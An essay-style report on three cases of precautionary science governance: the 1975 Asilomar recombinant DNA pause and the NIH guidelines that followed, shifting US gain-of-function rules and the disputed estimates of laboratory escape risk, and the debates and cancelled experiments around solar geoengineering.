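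Nobody had the power to enforce the pause. Grace attributes the compliance to informal social pressure, and notes that the committee kept its list short partly so that others would accept it. Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the easy method, were among the eleven signatories, which also helped. The two refugees who made the request to Joliot had no such standing.

### Four days at Asilomar

More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar in late February 1975, along with some lawyers and journalists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes three working groups that had assessed the hazards of plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The discussion stalled because nobody could measure the risks. On the last evening, the lawyers explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if an experiment hurt someone. Berg, who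 remembered some of the audience turning pale, thought the session changed the outcome.

The organisers wrote their recommendations overnight. They expected to lose a vote, so they planned to present the document as their own. When one of them, Sydney Brenner, asked for a show of hands anyway, an observer never counted more than five or six against.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead, with precautions to match the estimated risk. It described four levels of precaution, from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. It advised against some experiments for the time being, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that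 might make something harmful.

For much of the work on tumour viruses, the pause in effect lasted longer than seven months. The organisers allowed most experiments joining virus DNA to bacterial vectors only in hosts proven unable to grow outside the laboratory, and biologists were still developing such hosts in February 1975.

### The NIH guidelines

NIH adopted interim rules at once and in June 1976 issued full guidelines, which combined two kinds of barrier. Its announcement, NIH (1976), acknowledges that the guidelines were stricter than the conference had recommended.

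Physical containment had four levels. P1 was ordinary good microbiological practice. P2 and P3 added safety cabinets, restricted access and laboratories kept at lower pressure than the rest of the building so that air would not leak out. P4 required a separate, specially built facility.

Biological containment for *E. coli* had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the K12 strain with existing vectors. For EK2, biologists had to disable the host or the vector genetically, for instance by making the bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature. They also had to show in the laboratory that the foreign DNA would almost never survive elsewhere. EK3 required confirmation in animals, including humans or other primates. NIH assigned each permitted experiment both a physical containment (P) level and an EK level, so that one barrier might hold if the other failed. Singer reports that by January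 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

NIH could control the research effectively because it funded most of it. The guidelines bound its own laboratories and its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors, who could lose their funding for violations. Other federal agencies later required their own researchers to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry did.

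The matter was far from settled outside the laboratories. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a containment laboratory, voted for its own three-month moratorium. It appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended rules much like NIH's. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

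NIH relaxed the guidelines by the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, when it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Berg and colleagues had recommended this approach in 1975, starting with the strictest protection and revising it as knowledge improved.

### Should they have known better?

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without one documented hazard to public health. He also told Grace that the committee's members had thought all along that the risk was probably little or none, though none of them would have put it at zero. If he remembered correctly, the lack of accidents doesn't show that they were wrong.

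At least one scientist had a good argument for safety in advance. In September 1974 Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, wrote to Berg that bacteria in nature, including those in the gut, pick up foreign DNA all the time. He argued that if the new combinations had any advantage in the wild, they would already be common there, so only laboratory workers were at risk.

Davis was largely right, but his colleagues had some reason to doubt his premise that genes often moved between species in nature. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, Cohen argued that plasmids had apparently not moved genes between species on a large scale, because the common bacteria had stayed so distinct. Cohen's later remarks about Asilomar show that he was no alarmist, and if he thought such exchanges were uncommon, Berg could hardly have treated Davis's premise as settled. Davis's argument is also less reassuring about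 genes that people choose and combine, because those combinations may never have occurred in nature.

### Would the precautions have worked?

If the danger had been real, halving the rate in Grace's example of monthly escapes would have reduced the number of escapes in a century from 1,200 to 600 and halved the number of stomach aches.

For a harm that can happen only once, however, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one escape. If escapes occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The table applies this formula to a century, assuming that any escape would be catastrophic.

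| Escapes expected in a century without precautions | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if precautions halve the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (one a month) | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the precautions lengthen the average wait for disaster from one month to two, which is the extra month that Grace mentions. In the last row, the same precautions remove half the danger. Halving the rate of escapes is therefore nearly useless only when catastrophic escapes are frequent, and escapes can be frequent without being catastrophic. If one escape in a million led to disaster, monthly escapes would carry a risk of about 0.12 per cent a century, and the precautions would cut it to 0.06 per cent.

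The organisers also expected weakened bacteria to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", far more than a factor of two. A millionfold reduction would turn one escape a month into one in about 83,000 years. Even if any escape were certain to cause a catastrophe, the risk would then be only about 0.12 per cent a century.

The weakened bacteria were hardier than people believed. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Grace that the usual method was to delete a gene the bacterium needed to make some nutrient. Ordinary *E. coli* in guts and sewers still make that nutrient and release it when they break open. When Church and his colleagues tested some of the disabled strains alongside broken wild bacteria, the disabled strains survived. This doesn't tell us how much protection was lost, but it does reveal a flaw in a barrier that was counted on for several orders of magnitude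 of protection.

It is also unclear what the scientists would have done if the risks had looked worse. They could have moved experiments to a stricter level or added to the list of deferred work. Stopping the field would have been much harder, because the people deciding wanted to do the experiments. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe. Pollack, whose telephone call led to the pause, said he would probably have talked himself out of his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

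The precautions did make labs safer in one way that had little to do with recombinant DNA. Many biochemists had moved into the field without learning how to handle microbes. They sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth, and experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pour gallons of live culture down the sink. The guidelines forced the newcomers to learn better habits, which also protected them from natural pathogens.

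### The case that they overreacted

Three of the eleven signatories turned against the process. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. He later recalled a delay of a couple of years, during which he thought about regulations instead of science. Boyer found Asilomar a nightmare. Cohen complained of an "almost religious fervor" and said that people with contrary opinions were afraid to voice them. At the end of the meeting, he voted against letting the organisers write up a consensus afterwards, and remembered only two other hands going up. One was Watson's, and the other may have been the geneticist Joshua Lederberg's, though this is doubtful.

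If Cohen is right about the atmosphere, the lopsided votes are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, but the decision could still have been right. Watson's objection about delay is stronger, because the work was valuable and the delay was certain, while the hazards were conjecture. Still, delaying some experiments by a couple of years was a small loss if the chance of an epidemic was anything like what careful people then thought possible.

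Berg replied that the scientists had no data and made the prudent choice. He also believed that they won the public's trust because the people with the most to gain from the experiments had raised the alarm. But in 1977 he told a senator that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Baltimore maintains that things would have been "a lot worse" if they had kept quiet. He may be right, but their openness also helped to attract the attention of Cambridge and Congress, and nobody can know what would have happened without the letter.

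### The case that they protected themselves

Other critics thought the scientists had looked after their own interests. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, calls Asilomar "an inherently political event". In her view, it was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda. Krimsky objected that the organisers looked only at experiments the participants wanted to do. He also suggested that they declined to publish one working group's dissent at length because visible disagreement might have invited outsiders to take over.

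The organisers were open about wanting to avoid legislation. Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", which she thought would be inflexible. The quick relaxation of the guidelines gives her argument some support, since Congress might have taken much longer to amend a law. But scientists who cared only about getting back to work would also have welcomed the relaxation, so it doesn't show what the organisers' motives were. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, made a better objection when he told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits "is a social decision". The Cambridge review board later gave residents a say, and it settled on rules close to the experts' own.

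Leaving out weapons is harder to defend. Baltimore announced at the opening session that the conference would not discuss them, and the organisers later explained that they felt they had no influence over germ warfare and no special competence to judge it. Many people also thought that diplomats had already dealt with the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Baltimore also wrote to the American arms control agency after the conference to ask whether the treaty covered weapons made with recombinant DNA.

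The Asilomar conference concentrated on accidents, which proved unlikely, and set aside deliberate misuse. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that Soviet weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques. I doubt that a session on weapons at Asilomar would have stopped their secret programme, since a treaty had not.

### Experiments already within reach

Even the work that Berg and colleagues wanted to defer consisted of "feasible experiments". Baltimore told Grace that he had not imagined anything like the easy method of splicing DNA before it appeared, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted it. Grace also searched for earlier predictions and found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead.

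The organisers also did not try to look far ahead when they had the chance. In 1978 Singer called predicting the dates of scientific advances "a foolish exercise". Berg later explained that they had put off other issues until those became "imminent and estimable". That policy suits a danger that grows slowly and comes with warning. The scientists called for a pause about a year after learning of the easy method and had full guidelines after three years. This delay was safe because the early experiments were harmless.

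### The 2025 meeting

In February 2025 more than 300 people gathered at Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary summit, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that the organisers deliberately invited a wider range of people than in 1975, including social scientists, artists and 60 younger "next-generation leaders". They also widened the agenda to cover pathogens and weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells, and the release of engineered organisms into bodies and ecosystems.

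The summit produced no single statement. Over the next three months participants drafted and revised shorter texts called entreaties, and the organisers published the 27 that at least 10 per cent of attendees endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) describes one that condemns biological weapons, a subject the first meeting had excluded. Another suggests levels of access to data for AI models in biology, like the safety levels for laboratories. People in that discussion already had a discouraging example in Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of its publication a user had put the data back and posted the result online.

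A 10 per cent threshold shows that an idea has some support, but the votes in 1975 were nearly unanimous. According to *Science*'s report of the summit, as relayed by Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky virus research, participants agreed on drawing red lines around weapons and mirror life. They reached no consensus on AI, synthetic cells, dangerous pathogens or engineered bacteria on farms. Wain-Hobson thought it absurd to agree about mirror bacteria that might be a decade away but not about engineered flu viruses already in laboratory freezers. The contrast is less absurd than he suggests, because hardly anyone's career yet depends on making mirror bacteria. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had attended both meetings, was disappointed because he could not find a clear agenda.

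## Why did rules for gain-of-function research keep changing?

In 1974, molecular biologists postponed the experiments that worried them most, but by the time an argument broke out in 2011 over laboratory-made bird flu viruses, researchers had already made them. Since then the United States, which funded the work, has twice suspended funding for such research and has issued at least five sets of rules. The rules kept changing partly because officials defined dangerous experiments by their results, which nobody can reliably predict. The rules were also easy to replace because they rested on executive branch decisions rather than a law passed by Congress.

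### Which experiments count?

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that "gain of function", in its broad sense, means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. That would include the bacteria that Cohen and Boyer altered in 1973 and most organisms genetically engineered since. American policy has concentrated on a small subset of this work, research that alters pathogens in ways that might let them cause a pandemic.

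Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, found the term "gain-of-function" misleadingly broad. They preferred "potential pandemic pathogens," meaning new microbes likely both to make people seriously ill and to spread efficiently among them. Officials used similar wording in their 2017 and 2024 policies, then returned to "dangerous gain-of-function research" in 2025.

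Better terms have not settled which experiments the rules should cover. A researcher applying for funding has to predict whether an altered virus will spread more easily or do more harm, and often only the experiment can show this. Even then, a flu virus that spreads between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans, may not spread between people. A definition broad enough to cover experiments with unexpected results would also cover a lot of ordinary work on drugs and vaccines.

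### From bird flu to Covid

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a form of the virus that was contagious among mammals. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Both wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic, which some influenza experts doubted.

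The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the two papers, but both eventually appeared. In 2012, H5N1 researchers voluntarily agreed to pause their work. They resumed in January 2013, and the government released new rules the following month, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

In 2014 the government stopped new funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause such work voluntarily. Lipsitch and Inglesby report that NIH identified 18 projects that might fit this description. The pause did not cover disease surveillance or vaccine development, and was to last until the government had weighed the risks and adopted a permanent policy.

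That policy, introduced in 2017, required funding agencies to refer proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose reviewers gave non-binding advice. In about the first five years, they reviewed three projects, all referred by NIH, and approved them all. According to the Congressional Research Service, two of the projects dated from before the 2014 pause and ended in 2019, and the researchers on the third switched to safer methods.

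Three projects in five years could mean that such work is rare, or that agencies seldom referred it. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, argues the latter, writing that NIH kept funding experiments with SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the 2014 pause and that the HHS panel never reviewed them after 2017. Outsiders cannot easily check how much else the reviewers missed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the policy left it unclear how HHS reviewed and approved proposals. In 2026 GAO found that HHS still did not consistently reveal how many projects involved such pathogens.

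Covid exposed another weakness in the rules. Reviewers had concentrated on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect, but Covid had a low fatality rate and did enormous damage because it was so contagious. The government's advisers proposed dropping the requirement of high lethality (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the new policy an A minus.

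The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) recounts. The deadline of 2 September passed without a new policy.

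In the meantime, NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Hardly any of the 40 projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and fierce opponent of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had nullified the order by not reporting their own projects. He offered no proof of their motives, but the list plainly did not match the fear behind the order, since it omitted nearly all work on flu and coronaviruses.

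### The 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) dated its replacement, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 20 July and released it eight days later. Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens. The new one covers any biological agent and applies two tests. Research meets one test if it seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of doing so:

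1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

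The other test is whether the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as serious losses of farm trade or a surge of patients that impairs the health system. Without this test, the seven outcomes would cover many routine studies of drug resistance.

Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both tests. If a project only might meet them, a single independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. The board checks that the work will stay outside the banned category, and the researchers must alter their experiments where necessary to keep it there. Reviewers under the 2017 policy could decide whether dangerous work was worth the risk, but this board does not. Banned work carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, while work needing review has a "non-trivial likelihood" of one. The policy attaches no number to either phrase, so the line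 between the two groups is a matter of judgement.

Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either group, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. Anyone whose experiment unexpectedly falls into either group must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

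The largest gap in the rules is privately funded work, which the United States Government acknowledges it could not stop without new legislation. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must look for gain-of-function work funded by others and report it every year, but those with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight.

Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains legal and eligible for funding unless it involves a listed foreign entity. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. This is a sensible control point because a design cannot infect anybody until someone builds it, but laboratories outside the ban's reach also have access to published designs. A White House group is to monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

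Implementation has been slow. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to publish guidance. Those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November, counting from 20 July. Another part of the policy allows 180 days for guidance, which would move that deadline to mid-January 2027. By early December, neither the board nor NIH's guidance appears to have been announced. The projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay suspended until both exist, so a pause that was meant to last about four months has lasted well over a year.

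Lipsitch had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity, but he said the new one might turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. That uncertainty may lead cautious researchers to avoid useful projects that the board would have allowed.

### How likely is an escape?

The 2014 pause was supposed to lead to an agreed estimate of the risk, but it led to two estimates that differ by a factor of about forty million.

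Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the probability that a laboratory worker becomes infected, p₁, by the probability that the infection spreads worldwide, p₂, and by the number of people a pandemic would kill:

expected deaths = p₁ × p₂ × (world population × share infected × share of those infected who die)

For p₁ they used American records from 2004 to 2010, which show four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. In published models, p₂ ranges from 5 to 60 per cent. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion at the time of the estimate. They assumed that 1 to 60 per cent of those infected would die. The higher figure is close to the death rate recorded for H5N1 at the time.

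They estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths in a pandemic, and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Multiplying their inputs gives between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths in a pandemic. The "2 million" looks like a mistake, since a pandemic of that size would give an expected toll of only 200 at the low end. The 2,000 is about right, and their upper figure is roughly the right size.

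Fouchier answered in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that averages across American laboratories ignore the precautions in his own. His staff work through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets. They are vaccinated against the strain they study, take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure and go into quarantine. He calculated that an infection there would occur less than once in a million years, and an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion. This table puts both chains on the same footing, one laboratory for one year:

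| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| The infection spreads | 1 in 20 to 3 in 5 | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Both happen | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths if they do | 17 million to 1.6 billion | No figure given |
| Expected deaths | 1,700 to 1.9 million | At most 0.05, using the toll above |

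Fouchier thought their death toll unrealistic, but it plays no part in the gap between the probabilities. That gap comes from eight changes:

| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counts fewer than one infection, not four, because none involved a virus | 4 |
| Assumes 10 people with access, not the average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
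| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |

Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, together account for a factor of 100,000, and the other five changes account for a factor of about 400. Fouchier wrote that the size of the first factor, the 10, was unknown and that he was assuming it. In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called it arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. The factor of 100 for quarantine assumes that it cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 people to one, a partner at home. But a partner is much more likely to catch flu from the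 worker than a passing acquaintance is, so the risk would fall by much less than a hundredfold.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Drugs and quarantine, for example, both fail if nobody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, even the strictest quarantine cannot cut the chance of spread by more than a factor of ten. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three accidents that had recently been reported at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In each, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless or uncontaminated, so precautions inside that laboratory could not have protected the people who received it.

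Some of the smaller factors are doubtful too. When nobody has seen an event in N laboratory-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/N. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the rate could be as high as 0.15 per cent, close to the original 0.2 per cent. The factor for vaccines and drugs may also count their effect twice, because many of the workers in the American records already had such protection.

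Suppose we grant Fouchier everything except the three round numbers. His laboratory would then cause a pandemic once every 330,000 to 4 million years, on average. With the death toll implied by Lipsitch and Inglesby's inputs, we should still expect between 4 and 5,000 deaths a year. The top of this range rests on the extreme assumption that the virus would infect over a third of humanity and kill 60 per cent of those infected. Fouchier is right that the recorded death rate for H5N1 leaves out people whose illness was too mild to report, though nobody knows how many there were.

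Experience doesn't show which of the two estimates is right, either. Fouchier noted that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. But at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, twenty laboratories working for ten years would have only 0.4 infections on average, so both sides would predict a clean record.

The government commissioned its own assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. That range covers all such American laboratories together, so it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but far higher than Fouchier's. Even the low end, one in 50,000 a year, is a lot of risk to accept for research without clear benefits.

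### Is the research worth the risk?

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that nature is the greater threat. Flu pandemics have occurred about every thirty years over the past century, and Fouchier thinks the next is far more likely to come from animals than from a laboratory. Experiments can show which changes in a wild virus deserve attention. CDC scientists say they sent teams to Cambodia after finding that H5N1 samples from there had mutations identified in the ferret studies. Before 2011, nobody could be sure that H5N1 could spread between mammals. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

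Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that gain-of-function research should be compared with whatever else the money could buy, such as better surveillance or safer studies of the same viruses. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list of dangerous mutations can mislead. The virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, and experts relying on that sign might have focused on other viruses. No one had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. Publishing the results also gives instructions to anyone who might want to misuse them. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) draws on the Nuremberg Code on medical research to add that experiments endangering life are acceptable only if safer methods cannot provide the same benefits.

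In 2011 Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 he was defending the work by arguing that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people. If so, the experiment is safer but also less informative about human pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that one in four ferret-adapted strains is truly dangerous to humans. The risk then falls to a quarter, but three of every four warnings based on such strains direct health officials to the wrong virus. They think this could make the research worse than useless for surveillance. That goes too far, because a warning that was right one time in four would still help officials if very few wild strains were dangerous. However, nobody has shown that the warnings are right even that often.

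The case against making new pandemic-capable flu viruses therefore looks stronger than the case for it, at least until someone shows that the results improve predictions. That argument does not apply to most of what people call gain-of-function research. Much of the tuberculosis work that NIH suspended carries no comparable risk, and a vague ban that stops it loses the benefits of that work while adding little safety.

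### Are these rules still pre-emptive?

The 2012 pause began after researchers had learned how to make such viruses but before the viruses had caused any harm. It could lower the chance of an accident by reducing the number of people making them, but it could not undo what researchers had learned since 2010. Reviewing the work before funding it would have been less disruptive, since officials could have asked for a safer design before there were any results to suppress.

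The later rules are harder to classify as reactions or precautions because scientists still disagree about where Covid came from. If it escaped from a laboratory, the policies of 2024 and 2026 responded to a harm that had already happened. If it came from animals, a pandemic with a different cause led officials to guard against a laboratory accident that has yet to occur. Either way, officials added less lethal pathogens to the rules only after one had spread around the world. The ban on funding mirror organisms is the clearest exception, because nobody has made such an organism.

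## What have warnings about solar geoengineering achieved?

Nobody can yet cool the planet on purpose. Since the 1960s, scientists have discussed doing so by reflecting sunlight, and the idea drew wide attention in 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research on it. Warnings have since helped end a few very small outdoor experiments and made governments reluctant to endorse the technology. But no treaty bans its use, and one private company has raised $75 million to develop it.

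### How it would work

The leading proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection, or SAI. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another material into the stratosphere, which begins about 10 km up. The gas forms tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the world by up to 0.5 °C for about a year and a half, according to the European Parliament briefing *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026). The droplets last only one to three years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. Cooling the world by 1 °C would take roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Pinatubo released.

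The mechanism is known, but most of the equipment does not exist yet. Aircraft that can carry heavy loads high enough would take about a decade to develop, and nobody has a proven way to make particles of a uniform size at that altitude. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025) notes that distribution and monitoring systems are also missing. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of two decades to build the whole infrastructure, though some researchers think existing aircraft could start sooner at lower altitudes. Cost estimates for one degree of cooling range from $2.5 billion a year or less to tens of billions, and a large country could afford even the higher figure.

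### What people fear

Particles released anywhere in the stratosphere spread widely, so no country could cool only itself, and the effects would be uneven. In models that hold the global temperature steady while carbon dioxide keeps rising, average rainfall decreases, partly because the extra carbon dioxide makes the atmosphere more stable. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that for some regions the models differ even on whether rainfall would increase or decrease. A country that suffered a drought might blame whoever was spraying, and scientists would struggle to prove or disprove the accusation, because droughts also happen naturally.

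Another fear is termination shock. Reflecting sunlight hides the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases, so if the spraying stopped, the hidden warming would return over one or two decades. If the programme had been hiding 1 °C, temperatures would rise by 0.5 to 1 °C a decade, about one and a half to three times the present rate of 0.35 °C. A short trial that hid very little warming would be easy to stop. But Erbach writes that even with ambitious emission cuts, a full programme would have to run for around a century. Such a programme is an extreme case of what Collingridge called entrenchment, because stopping becomes more dangerous the longer and more heavily people rely on it.

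Critics also fear that the prospect of a cheap fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment with almost 2,300 people, which Erbach cites, learning about solar geoengineering changed neither their behaviour nor the climate policies they said they supported. But the public does not set energy policy directly. In July 2026 Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), a newsletter, reported that George David Banks, a former energy adviser to President Trump, was urging Republicans to support research as an "insurance policy" that would allow continued use of fossil fuels for a time. This is very close to what the critics predicted, although it is one former adviser's proposal and not yet policy.

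### Rules on paper

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, adopted the closest thing to a global rule on geoengineering. Their decision invites governments to prevent climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered. It exempts small-scale research in controlled settings but sets no numerical limit for "small". The ETC Group, which campaigns against new technologies, helped bring about the decision, according to the Salata Institute (2024), a climate institute at Harvard. The parties reaffirmed the decision in November 2024. Governments can decline the invitation, although people often call it a moratorium, and the United States has never joined the convention.

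Attempts to go further at the UN have failed. In 2024 Switzerland led a proposal at the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering, but delegates could not agree even on that. According to Lazard, two resolutions have been proposed at the Assembly and neither passed.

A campaign for a ban has achieved more. In January 2022, more than 60 scientists called for an international non-use agreement (Geoengineering Monitor, *Quarterly Review I Part 2*, 2022). The campaign, called the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, argues that current institutions cannot fairly govern deployment on a planetary scale. It asks governments for five commitments, including no public funding, outdoor experiments or patents for the technology. In July 2025, all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for such an agreement. In April 2026, the governments of the European Union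 called for a moratorium on deployment, but not on all research. These political positions do not legally bind companies.

Some American states have banned solar geoengineering, but sources disagree about how many. Poulin names two with bans on deployment, Tennessee and Florida. A University of Houston report, described by Solar Geoengineering Updates, lists bans in three of the 38 states where legislators have introduced bills since 2023. Erbach counts four states with bans on experiments. The capability does not exist yet, but much of the support for banning it comes from people who believe that aircraft already spray chemicals to control the weather or the population, a conspiracy theory with no evidence behind it. A state ban can stop a local experiment, but it cannot keep out particles released elsewhere.

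### Experiments that never flew

In 2012 British researchers planned to test whether a balloon could hold up a long hose for pumping particles into the stratosphere. Their project, SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), would have used a hose 1 km high and sprayed only water. The ETC Group campaigned against it with support from Friends of the Earth. But *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, an overview from the solar geoengineering news site SRM360, attributes the cancellation to the discovery that two of the researchers held a patent on related technology.

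Harvard researchers proposed SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, in 2014. A balloon would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and then steered its instruments back through the plume to see how the particles behaved. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) points out that this is less material than an ordinary flight emits. Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, whose members included Talati.

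The first flight, planned for 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and environmental groups objected. Scientific American reported that critics also complained the project had not engaged with local communities. SRM360 writes that the Swedish government cancelled the flight, while Talati writes that the researchers called it off because of the opposition and the committee's advice. The researchers considered moving the experiment to the United States but abandoned it in March 2024.

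A third project got as far as spraying in April 2024, when scientists from the University of Washington began releasing sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten low clouds. They had checked that the work was legal but had not consulted the city, and the council stopped it within about two months. Independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

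### Who is doing the work now

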